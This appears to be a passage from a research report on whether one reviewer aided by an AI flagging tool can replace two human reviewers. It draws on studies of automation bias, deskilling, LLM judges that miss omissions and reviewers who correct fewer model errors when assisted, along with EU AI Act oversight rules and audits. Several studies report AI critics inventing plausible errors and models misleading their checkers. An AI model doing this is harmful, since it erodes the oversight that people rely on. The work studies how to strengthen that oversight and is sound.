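Test sets like these exaggerate the effect on overall performance because they include so many cancers that the software missed (14 of 40 in Taib's set). If a tool misses one cancer in ten and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on those cancers, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. That is still more than half of a five-point non-inferiority margin, not counting any gain from correct flags. Readers might also trust a tool more if it seldom fails, which would increase the loss in sensitivity on the cancers it misses.

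### Judging first and seeing the flags afterwards

An obvious precaution is to have readers judge before they see the flags, but they might search carelessly the first time if they expect the flags to catch what they miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this by comparing flags shown from the start with flags shown after a first judgement, which participants could then confirm or change. Judging first led to fewer missed cancers overall and no more false alarms.

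Judging first made participants miss more of the cancers that the tool correctly flagged (11%, against 6% when they saw the flags from the start), presumably because some of them stuck to their first answer. The better order therefore depends on what share of cancers the tool flags. If it flags nine in ten, the five-point difference lowers overall sensitivity by 4.5 points, and judging first would have to raise sensitivity on the remaining tenth by 45 points to make up for it. If the tool flags only half the cancers, a gain of five points on the other half would be enough. Laboratory sets usually contain many tool failures, which favours judging first.

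Judging mammograms before seeing the AI's recommendation gave radiologists in Milan little protection against its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the wrong recommendation before judging followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). Those who judged first abandoned a correct answer for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

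These rates measure slightly different things. A radiologist who saw the recommendation first might have made the same mistake without it, but one who judged first had to abandon a correct answer, so the second rate is, if anything, more worrying. With six readers, a real difference of ten points in either direction could also have gone unnoticed. Recording a first judgement at least lets a firm see how often people change it and reject changes from "error" to "no error" that are based on a missing flag.

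### Showing evidence or confidence

Pesapane's team also showed the radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when they saw the advice first and 17.2% when they saw it second, about half as often as without heatmaps.

There are two reasons to expect heatmaps to help less in ordinary use. The round with heatmaps came last, after the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. More seriously, the researchers had altered the recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still reflected what the software had computed, so a mismatch between the two could have alerted the radiologists to an error. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation, so there may be no mismatch to notice. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach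 radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* warns that such a map shows where the software looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Confidence scores may also help reviewers in some cases and mislead them in others. RSNA's press release lists them among possible safeguards, though Dratsch's experiment didn't test them. The software in Taib's experiment gave each mark a score from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did after seeing the marks. The low scores may have reassured them that the feature was harmless. That would explain why specificity rose on false flags, but a low score on a real cancer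 could wrongly reassure readers.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their grades after seeing an AI's output. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI identified, and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. Flags are meant to make reviewers look again, and added confidence alone does not help them catch errors.

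### False flags and rare targets

The more often a tool flags clean items, the less a flag should change a reviewer's mind. If a tool flags 90% of targets and 70% of clean items, much as the older mammography software did, a flag multiplies the odds that an item contains a target by only about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7), so reviewers can reasonably ignore most flags. The absence of a flag cuts the odds to a third (0.1 ÷ 0.3). Alberdi and colleagues also noted that, with so many distracting marks, their absence could be more informative than their presence.

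If a better tool flags 90% of targets and only 10% of clean items, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is a target by nine, and the absence of a flag divides them by nine. Reviewers then have good reason to take flags seriously and to be less suspicious of unflagged items. Fewer false flags can therefore make reviewers less likely to ignore flags, but also less likely to catch targets the tool misses. Even a reviewer who weighs the evidence perfectly will pass some unflagged targets that they would have caught without the tool. This may be a sensible trade, because it also avoids false alarms, but it counts against the reviewer in any comparison of sensitivity with two independent people.

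In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, practicing radiologists estimated the chance of cancer after learning a CAD tool's decision and its false-alarm rate. They took that rate into account when the tool reported a cancer but not when it reported none, although the rate matters in both cases.

Reviewers do not ignore flags altogether, either. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers re-examined the films of 315 women with cancer and 861 without. The software had marked 64% of all cases, yet readers were still much more likely to recall a woman if her case was marked, whether or not she had cancer. Part of that link must arise because the software marks features that readers would find suspicious anyway. False flags also take time, even when readers reject them. In Taib's experiment, the median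 reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and two-thirds of the cases were cancers, whereas screening finds fewer than one in 100, so the readers were probably more alert than in routine work. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that missing flags can lower suspicion than of how much they lower it in routine work, where targets are rare.

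### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

Outside radiology, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI system and to lose when the AI system was better.

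This pattern makes sense if people can't reliably tell which of the system's answers are wrong. Someone who is better than the system at a task is probably also better at spotting its mistakes, while someone who is worse will overrule it when it is right. By this reasoning, a reviewer whose tool is much more accurate than they are may add errors instead of removing them.

But to replace a second reviewer, a reviewer with a tool has to match two reviewers, not just the better of the reviewer and the tool. The firm's reviewer finds 40 errors alone and the tool flags 42. If they find 44 together, they do better than either alone but fall short of the 46 that two people find. A combination could also do worse than an excellent tool and still do better than two people. The pooled experiments covered many kinds of task and appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly predate current language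 models. Many of them had a person adopt or reject a system's answer, whereas a reviewer with a flagging tool can add the tool's finds to their own.

### Loss of skill with long use

Short experiments can't show how long-term use of a tool changes a reviewer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use software that highlights polyps (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) on live video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, the most important kind of polyp to find, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

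The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the patients before and after were different people, and the researchers didn't compare the centres with others that never adopted the software. The centres also became busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software, and hurried doctors find fewer polyps.

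Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were all highly experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have grown used to the highlighting and searched less actively when it was off. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for patients while it lasted. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a long period, then test them all without it.

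A decline of either kind would matter to the firm even if the tool never broke down. Its reviewer finds 80% of errors alone and 40% of the rest with the tool, for a total of 88%. If years of working with flags lowered the share the reviewer finds alone to 70%, and the tool still helped recover 40% of the rest, the total would fall to 82%. That is only two points above what the reviewer once achieved without the tool, and a test done in the first month would not have detected the decline.

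## Review of text written by language models

Errors in the firm's summaries are harder to spot than an irrelevant abstract. A language model writes right and wrong figures in the same confident prose, so the reviewer must check the source to tell them apart. The errors also take many forms, since a statement may be wrong, invented, or more certain than the source allows. If the summary leaves out something important, there is nothing on the page for the reviewer to question or the tool to flag. The tool is often a language model too, so it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary.

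### How many errors people catch unaided

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, describes a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors before "sending" the replies, and only one fixed all four. According to another summary, by the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

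All 20 physicians read the same drafts, so the results also give a rough estimate of how many errors two independent reviewers would have caught. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to fix each error. If 14 of the 20 miss an error, two physicians picked at random will both miss it 48% of the time (14 × 13 ÷ (20 × 19)). If the clinic acted on either physician's correction, the average pair would catch about 55% of the errors, compared with 33% for one physician, and the remaining 45% or so would still reach patients.

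These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only four errors. The physicians were also preparing replies, and someone paid to check summaries against their sources would probably do better. Still, the 80% assumed for the firm's reviewer may be too high.

Doctors' own estimates can't replace such a test, because they leave out the errors that the doctors didn't notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* is a survey of British general practitioners that includes 141 users of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Of these users, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

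### Counting errors in notes from AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and looked for errors in the 565 notes that resulted. The consultations were recorded or scripted, and no real patients took part. AI models did most of the checking:

- Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
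- Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the note and the transcript, under instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 candidates survived.

At least one of the surviving errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share is 24.8% excluding invented identity details and dates, which a linked patient record might have supplied correctly. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

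Two clinicians, one who had co-written the study and one with no connection to it, checked small samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. Together they upheld 32 of the 33 accepted errors they saw, so the list contains few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors. Fox and colleagues had drawn those 13 from rejected candidates that the models had rated important, so the 13 don't represent all the rejections. They do show that the count leaves out some real errors, and it may also leave out errors that none of the 12 searches proposed.

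The number of errors counted depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. When Fox and colleagues rechecked 1,295 candidate errors with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The firm therefore needs a written definition of a serious error before it compares two review arrangements. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags trivial problems could appear more sensitive than one who checks more carefully.

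The results also depended on the model. Under the strict instruction, the more lenient of the two verifying models found errors in 54.8% of the sampled notes and the stricter one in 27.8%. When a third model broke ties between them, the figure was only one percentage point above the stricter model's. An error that only one model accepted counted only if the third model accepted it too, so this rule could remove most of what the lenient model added, just as a strict arbiter can remove most of what a second human reviewer adds.

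Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this census, but 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people. Different standards could explain much of that gap. It could also arise because model reviewers are worse at confirming that something is missing, a possibility the same team examined in a companion study.

### Model judges and missing facts

The usual automatic check on a clinical note is a second model, called a judge, that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was intact and the other had a fact removed (298 pairs) or a statement added or altered (202 pairs).

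The researchers first had to establish what a complete note should contain. Two public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but the team built its list of facts from the transcripts because the notes were unreliable. All 98 notes it audited differed from their transcripts in at least one important respect, with an average of between seven and 11 such discrepancies per note.

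The researchers tried eight designs for the judge. Some asked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, while others also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and answered either once or eight times. When the flawed note contained an added or altered statement, the judge rated it below the intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design and counting ties as half. When the flawed note lacked a fact, the range was only 50% to 63%, and chance would give 50%.

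In ordinary work there is no intact version of the note for comparison, so the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note. The table shows how two of the eight designs performed on omissions, alongside two methods that worked better. Both designs asked about missing information and combined eight answers.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
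|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score out of ten | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the transcript's facts, then check each one, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure within a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve the ordinary judges, and none made them useful for finding omissions:

- Asking about missing information as well as unsupported statements produced more correct flags, but also many more false alarms.
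- Replacing the verdict with a score reduced both.
- Asking eight times instead of once helped slightly when the judge could compare pairs, but not enough to make its flags on single notes reliable.
- Telling one judge explicitly to report omissions nearly doubled the share it caught, from 13.1% to 25.6%, compared with a version of the instructions that didn't mention them. Its false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% that the researchers considered tolerable.
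- Letting software rewrite the instructions automatically brought gains in development that disappeared on new notes.

Listing the facts first worked better because the judge could then check the note for each fact, such as a penicillin allergy, rather than for anything that might be missing. Even so, this method missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. Both methods did badly when a fact missing from its proper section appeared under another heading, although such a note may still mislead someone who reads only the section where the fact belongs.

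These results probably understate what a more capable judge could do, because the main tests used one family of models without extended reasoning. A judge from a second family, using the scoring method, caught about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%, though it was still much better at finding added and altered statements than omissions. Another weakness is that the team chose the thresholds for the two list-based methods after seeing the results, and none of the thresholds carried over to real notes from the three scribes without adjustment. The team uses one of the tested judges in its own production work, but has released the notes, instructions and judgements for others to check.

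People don't seem to be especially weak at catching omissions, as model judges are. Fox and colleagues report that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. A model judge could therefore help a reviewer considerably with wrong statements but hardly at all with omissions. When the judge doesn't flag a note, the reviewer may also be reassured, as the radiologists were by the absence of marks, even though the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the note is complete.

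Biro's figures also allow a rough estimate of whether the list-based methods could replace a second physician. One physician catches 33% of errors and two catch 55%, so to match two, one physician would have to use the flags to catch about a third of the errors they would otherwise miss. That would still leave 45% of all errors uncaught. Assuming the tool flags omissions the physician missed as often as any others, the method that caught 36.9% would suffice if the physician accepted at least nine in ten correct flags, while the one that caught 24.6% would fall short even if the physician accepted them all. However, the two studies used different texts, and omissions that are hard for the tool to catch may also be hard for the physician.

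### CriticGPT and invented errors

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early attempt to help people review a model's work, is a version of GPT-4 trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code. To make sure the bugs were hard for a model to find, they checked that a model critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

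But the critic also described bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that these invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. In a flagging tool, an invented error can be worse than an ordinary false alarm because it comes with a plausible explanation that takes time to refute.

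In another part of the study, the reviewers started with the critic's comments already filled in. They kept or deleted comments more often than they added their own. These teams of reviewer and critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the person mainly helped by removing false alarms. The teams also wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working without the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not compare the teams with two people reviewing the same code separately.

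### When people check a model by asking it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who used a model to help them judge that model's own answers. In the first of two studies, 192 participants each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a language model and could change their answers. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen each participant's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly.

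| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Participant alone | 55% |
| Participant after questioning the model | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The model helped participants a great deal, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Their final answers were right about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right, but in only 72 of 192 cases (37.5%) when it was wrong, which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from its replies.

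Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Reading both didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That second comparison wasn't one of the study's planned tests, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, a firm could have its tool generate arguments both that a passage is an error and that it is correct.

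In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to research its claims. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Checking sources therefore does not guarantee that a reviewer will notice an error, particularly if they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer.

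Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Some of that success probably came from participants who knew answers the model couldn't give. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. A reviewer can add something by relying on expertise the model lacks, but that advantage will shrink as models improve.

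### Combining people and a model in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task much closer to the firm's. They asked online workers to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was accurate, and used high-quality human ratings as the reference standard. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five raters was right 80.6%. A fact-checking model that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. Its verdict on each sentence was the most common result of up to 50 runs.

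The researchers then tried accepting the model's verdict when more than 62% of its runs agreed and using the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They picked the threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. By these figures, the model was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences where its verdict was accepted, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

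For the 280 doubtful sentences, Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing raters the model's work. Only showing the search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters given this evidence were more accurate than unaided raters when the model's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and apparently no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at up to 86%, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. For the firm, this suggests a tool that shows the relevant source passage beside the summary and lets the reviewer decide whether they conflict.

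The study also allows an indirect comparison between one assisted person and several unaided people on these 280 sentences.

| Who rated the sentences | Round of the study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | | 60.5% |
| Majority of unaided raters | First | 71.3% |
| One unaided rater | Second | 69.3% |
| One rater with evidence | Second | 73.3% |
| One rater with evidence | Follow-up to the second | 75.1% |
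| Majority of raters with evidence | Follow-up to the second | 84.5% |

One rater with evidence was slightly more accurate than a majority vote of unaided raters. But many raters had practised by the later rounds, and a majority vote is different from acting whenever either of two reviewers marks a sentence. Overall accuracy also does not show how many of the inaccurate sentences each arrangement caught.

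Raters became much more accurate with practice. A single unaided rater was right on 75.1% of the full set in the first round and 82.7% in the third. By then, the evidence no longer helped on the doubtful sentences, and showing raters the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. In a trial with new reviewers, a tool could therefore appear to provide a benefit that a few weeks' practice would have brought anyway.

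### Do assisted reviewers still catch the model's mistakes?

A larger study from October 2026 suggests that assistance can remove much of the reason for having a person check a model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions of fact, reasoning and bias, and combined the answers of three people by vote. Without assistance, these groups were right 62.5% of the time, and the best-performing model was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the model often erred on different items, so accuracy would have been 78.0% if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either gave it.

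The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw three candidate answers from the model, with a reason for each. In the other, the model divided the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

| Assistance | Overall accuracy, unaided → assisted | Accuracy where the model was wrong, unaided → assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
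| Task divided into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The assisted groups corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but they also agreed with the model more often when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A firm that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance made little difference, even though its reviewers had become much worse at correcting the model's errors, which is what it needed them for. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so they don't prove that the assistance caused reviewers to correct fewer errors. DeepMind's results for raters who saw the model's verdict point in the same direction.

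The second kind of assistance also left people little to do. On one set of questions, the model had filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. A reviewer who receives a completed checklist from the flagging tool could likewise end up mostly reviewing the tool's answers.

Shi and colleagues also measured how closely errors coincided, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for errors on exactly the same items. The result was 0.41 for people paired with a model and 0.60 for the two models paired with each other. An unaided person therefore contributed more independent information than the second model. This information was hard to use, because one has to know when to believe the person. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and assistance, rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's did 0.3 percentage points worse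 on average than the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test with more than 420 participants, where choosing by confidence gained only 0.4 points over the model.

The same problem doesn't quite apply to a flagging tool, because a reviewer who finds an error can usually show that the error is real by pointing to the source. The firm can therefore act on errors found by either the reviewer or the tool.

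### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares one assisted reviewer with two independent reviewers on the same model-written text. Researchers could make this comparison by giving each summary and its source to three people, two working separately without the tool and one using it. They should assign people to these roles at random and keep them in those roles for several weeks, because someone who alternates has less chance to start relying on the flags. The unaided reviewers' separate decisions would also show what one person finds without help, without any additional reviews.

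The people who set the reference standard should list the important facts in each source before they see the summary. Otherwise they may overlook the same omissions as the reviewers. The researchers could add planted errors to the natural ones. They should report results for wrong statements, inventions and omissions separately, because a tool could match the second reviewer on wrong statements and inventions but fail badly on omissions. A combined figure might not show this if the test contained few omissions.

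The study would have to be large if reviewers performed like Biro's physicians. Suppose that both arrangements caught 55% of errors and their misses were unrelated. About half of the errors would then be caught by only one arrangement, and a five-point margin would require roughly 1,550 errors, four times the number calculated for the firm's more reliable reviewers. If one document in three contained an error, the study would need about 4,700 documents, each read by three people. Planting errors would reduce the number of documents needed, as would any tendency for the two arrangements to miss the same errors.

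It would also be worth testing two tools, one built on the model that wrote the summaries and one from another developer. For each tool, the researchers should record which errors it flags that the unaided reviewers missed, how many correct flags the assisted reviewers reject and how many false flags they accept. If the assisted reviewers fall short, these results would show whether the firm needs a better tool or a better way of presenting its flags.

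## Rules for human review and routine checks on it

A firm that replaces its second reviewer with a tool may also have to satisfy a regulator. The main European rule on human review requires that people can understand and overrule an AI system. It sets no target for how many errors they catch, so the firm still has to measure that.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The firm's summaries would probably be covered only if they fed into a decision in one of these areas, such as one about job applicants.

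Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires suppliers to deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The paper also objects that the Act concentrates on suppliers, although the bias can come from the setting in which people use a system as well as from its design.

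Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring double review. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

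The two-person check guards against false matches but not missed ones, because a face the system failed to match never reaches either person. Both people must confirm a match, so the check works like the rule "act only if both mark". Suppose each person would confirm 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both would confirm only 4% of false matches, but also only 81% of true ones.

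The two people's errors may not be independent, because both start from the same machine suggestion. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that one of the two may be the person operating the system.

These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the original date for systems such as these was 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

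### Guidance in screening and evidence reviews

The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines favour two readers of mammograms over one, with consensus or arbitration when they disagree. A 2021 review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments on screening, found the evidence too weak to judge how accurate AI would be in screening programmes. The EDITH trial should provide much better evidence.

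Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence synthesis, published a joint position on AI in 2025. They hold review authors responsible for any AI they use and ask them to report openly any AI that makes or suggests a judgement. Making authors responsible doesn't settle how many of the software's exclusions they should recheck.

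### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that such rules can make matters worse. Green first argues that people can't reliably do what the rules ask. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often replace a better answer with a worse one. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system, which weakens the case for a duty to "remain aware".

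The second step is that the rules legitimise tools that governments should have fixed or abandoned. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. It still allowed courts to use the scores in sentencing, provided judges kept their discretion. Green argues that judges often use this discretion in harsher and racially biased ways, so it can't correct a bad score.

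Oversight also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a facial recognition match, their chief blamed the investigation and said the technology hadn't failed, though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Later writers accept much of the evidence but ask when oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems, and proposes judging oversight by whether it reduces risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an account in which the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer with two minutes per summary and no copy of the source lacks access to the relevant knowledge, and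 one who is paid by the item may lack fitting intentions. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* also warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

Green partly agrees with these replies. Green also considers it an open question how far oversight can improve, and cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green would require them to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval. Agencies can use the four requirements to design oversight that might work, but only a test can show whether it does.

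Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can look up the right answer. Reviewers of the firm's summaries can check them against the source, so harmful overrides should be rarer. The argument about blame applies to the firm in full. If a manager removes the second reviewer and an unflagged error reaches a customer, it would be easy to blame the remaining reviewer for a loss that the manager's decision made likely.

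Rules can also target results. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how the United States does this for SNAP, its food-benefit programme. Every month, each state must draw a random sample of households receiving benefits. State auditors reopen the files, interview people again and collect new information. From October 2027, a state whose over- and underpayments come to 6% or more of benefits must pay part of the benefit bill. Unlike Article 14, this system measures results. However, some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the charge.

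### Auditing the items that passed

The firm can run a small version of the same audit by rechecking a random sample of the summaries that its reviewer passed. Teams that conduct systematic reviews have begun to do this with records that software excluded.

In *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (Lee and Kim, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 5 made the first pass through 436 records and excluded 339. Nobody confirmed the exclusions individually at the time. Lee and Kim later independently rechecked a random 100 of the 339 and found two that the model had wrongly excluded.

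Two in 100 is 2%, or about seven records in the whole pool. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7%, or roughly 1 to 24 records. That calculation assumes the sample is a tiny fraction of the pool, but it was nearly a third. Allowing for this narrows the range to between 2 and 21 records.

A miss rate of 2% sounds low, but it is a share of the excluded records, most of which were never relevant. Sensitivity depends on how the missed records compare with the relevant ones that got through:

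sensitivity = *T* ÷ (*T* + *m* × *N*),

where *T* is the number of targets found, *N* the number of items passed or excluded, and *m* the miss rate among them. People judged 59 of the model's surviving records eligible. With seven more among the exclusions, the model's sensitivity was about 90%. With 24 more, it was 71%.

The audit in *Mapping Integrative Decision-Making Frameworks in Advanced Cancer Care* looks stricter. The review team specified it in advance, with a 5% limit on wrong exclusions. They found one wrong exclusion in a sample of 151, and the upper end of their interval, 3.7%, was below the limit. The table applies the same formula to both reviews. For the cancer review, *T* is the number of records that people sent on to full-text reading.

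| | Lee and Kim | *Mapping Integrative Decision-Making Frameworks* |
|---|---|---|
| Records excluded before human screening | 339 | About 1,500 |
| Wrong exclusions in the sample | 2 of 100 | 1 of 151 |
| Estimated wrong exclusions in all | 7 | 10 |
| Relevant records that got through | 59 | 106 |
| Sensitivity, best estimate | 90% | 91% |
| Sensitivity at the upper end of the interval | 71% | 66% |

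The second review's miss rate was a third of the first's, but their estimated sensitivities are almost the same because the second review excluded far more records for each relevant one it kept. Its 5% limit on the miss rate would have allowed about 75 wrong exclusions, which implies a sensitivity of 59%. The limit should instead apply to the number of missed studies or to sensitivity.

The measured miss rate also depends on which excluded records are sampled. The cancer review sampled records excluded by either the AI or fixed rules, a wider pool than the one registered for the review. If the rules removed mostly obvious rejects, the AI's own miss rate was higher than the combined rate.

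When an audit finds misses, the team has to decide what to do about the items outside the sample. Lee and Kim left the other 239 exclusions unchecked, which they acknowledge as a limitation. At the usual pace of about 1 to 1.5 minutes per abstract, one person could have screened them in four to six hours. Checking them seems worthwhile for a review that ended with 48 studies. Lee and Kim also rechecked 100 exclusions from a later search and found no mistakes, but with a sample of that size, the miss rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

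The firm would have to recheck many summaries to estimate its reviewer's sensitivity precisely. Suppose it processes 50,000 summaries a year, and its assisted reviewer finds 2,200 of the 2,500 errors, a sensitivity of 88%. About 43,000 summaries pass, and they contain the other 300 errors. Rechecking 2,000 of the passed summaries should turn up about 14 errors, which would put sensitivity between 81% and 93%. The firm could narrow that range with the same number of rechecks by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, such as summaries that the tool scored just below its threshold, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

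The auditor can also miss errors, especially ones that a careful reviewer has already missed. The firm's second reviewer caught only six of the first one's ten misses. If an auditor did no better, the estimate of missed errors would be about 180 instead of 300, and the reviewer's sensitivity would appear to be 92%. So the audit needs more time per item than ordinary review, and preferably two people. Mixing in some summaries that the reviewer marked also helps, because the auditors then can't assume that a colleague has passed every item.

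### Planted errors, flag counts and re-testing

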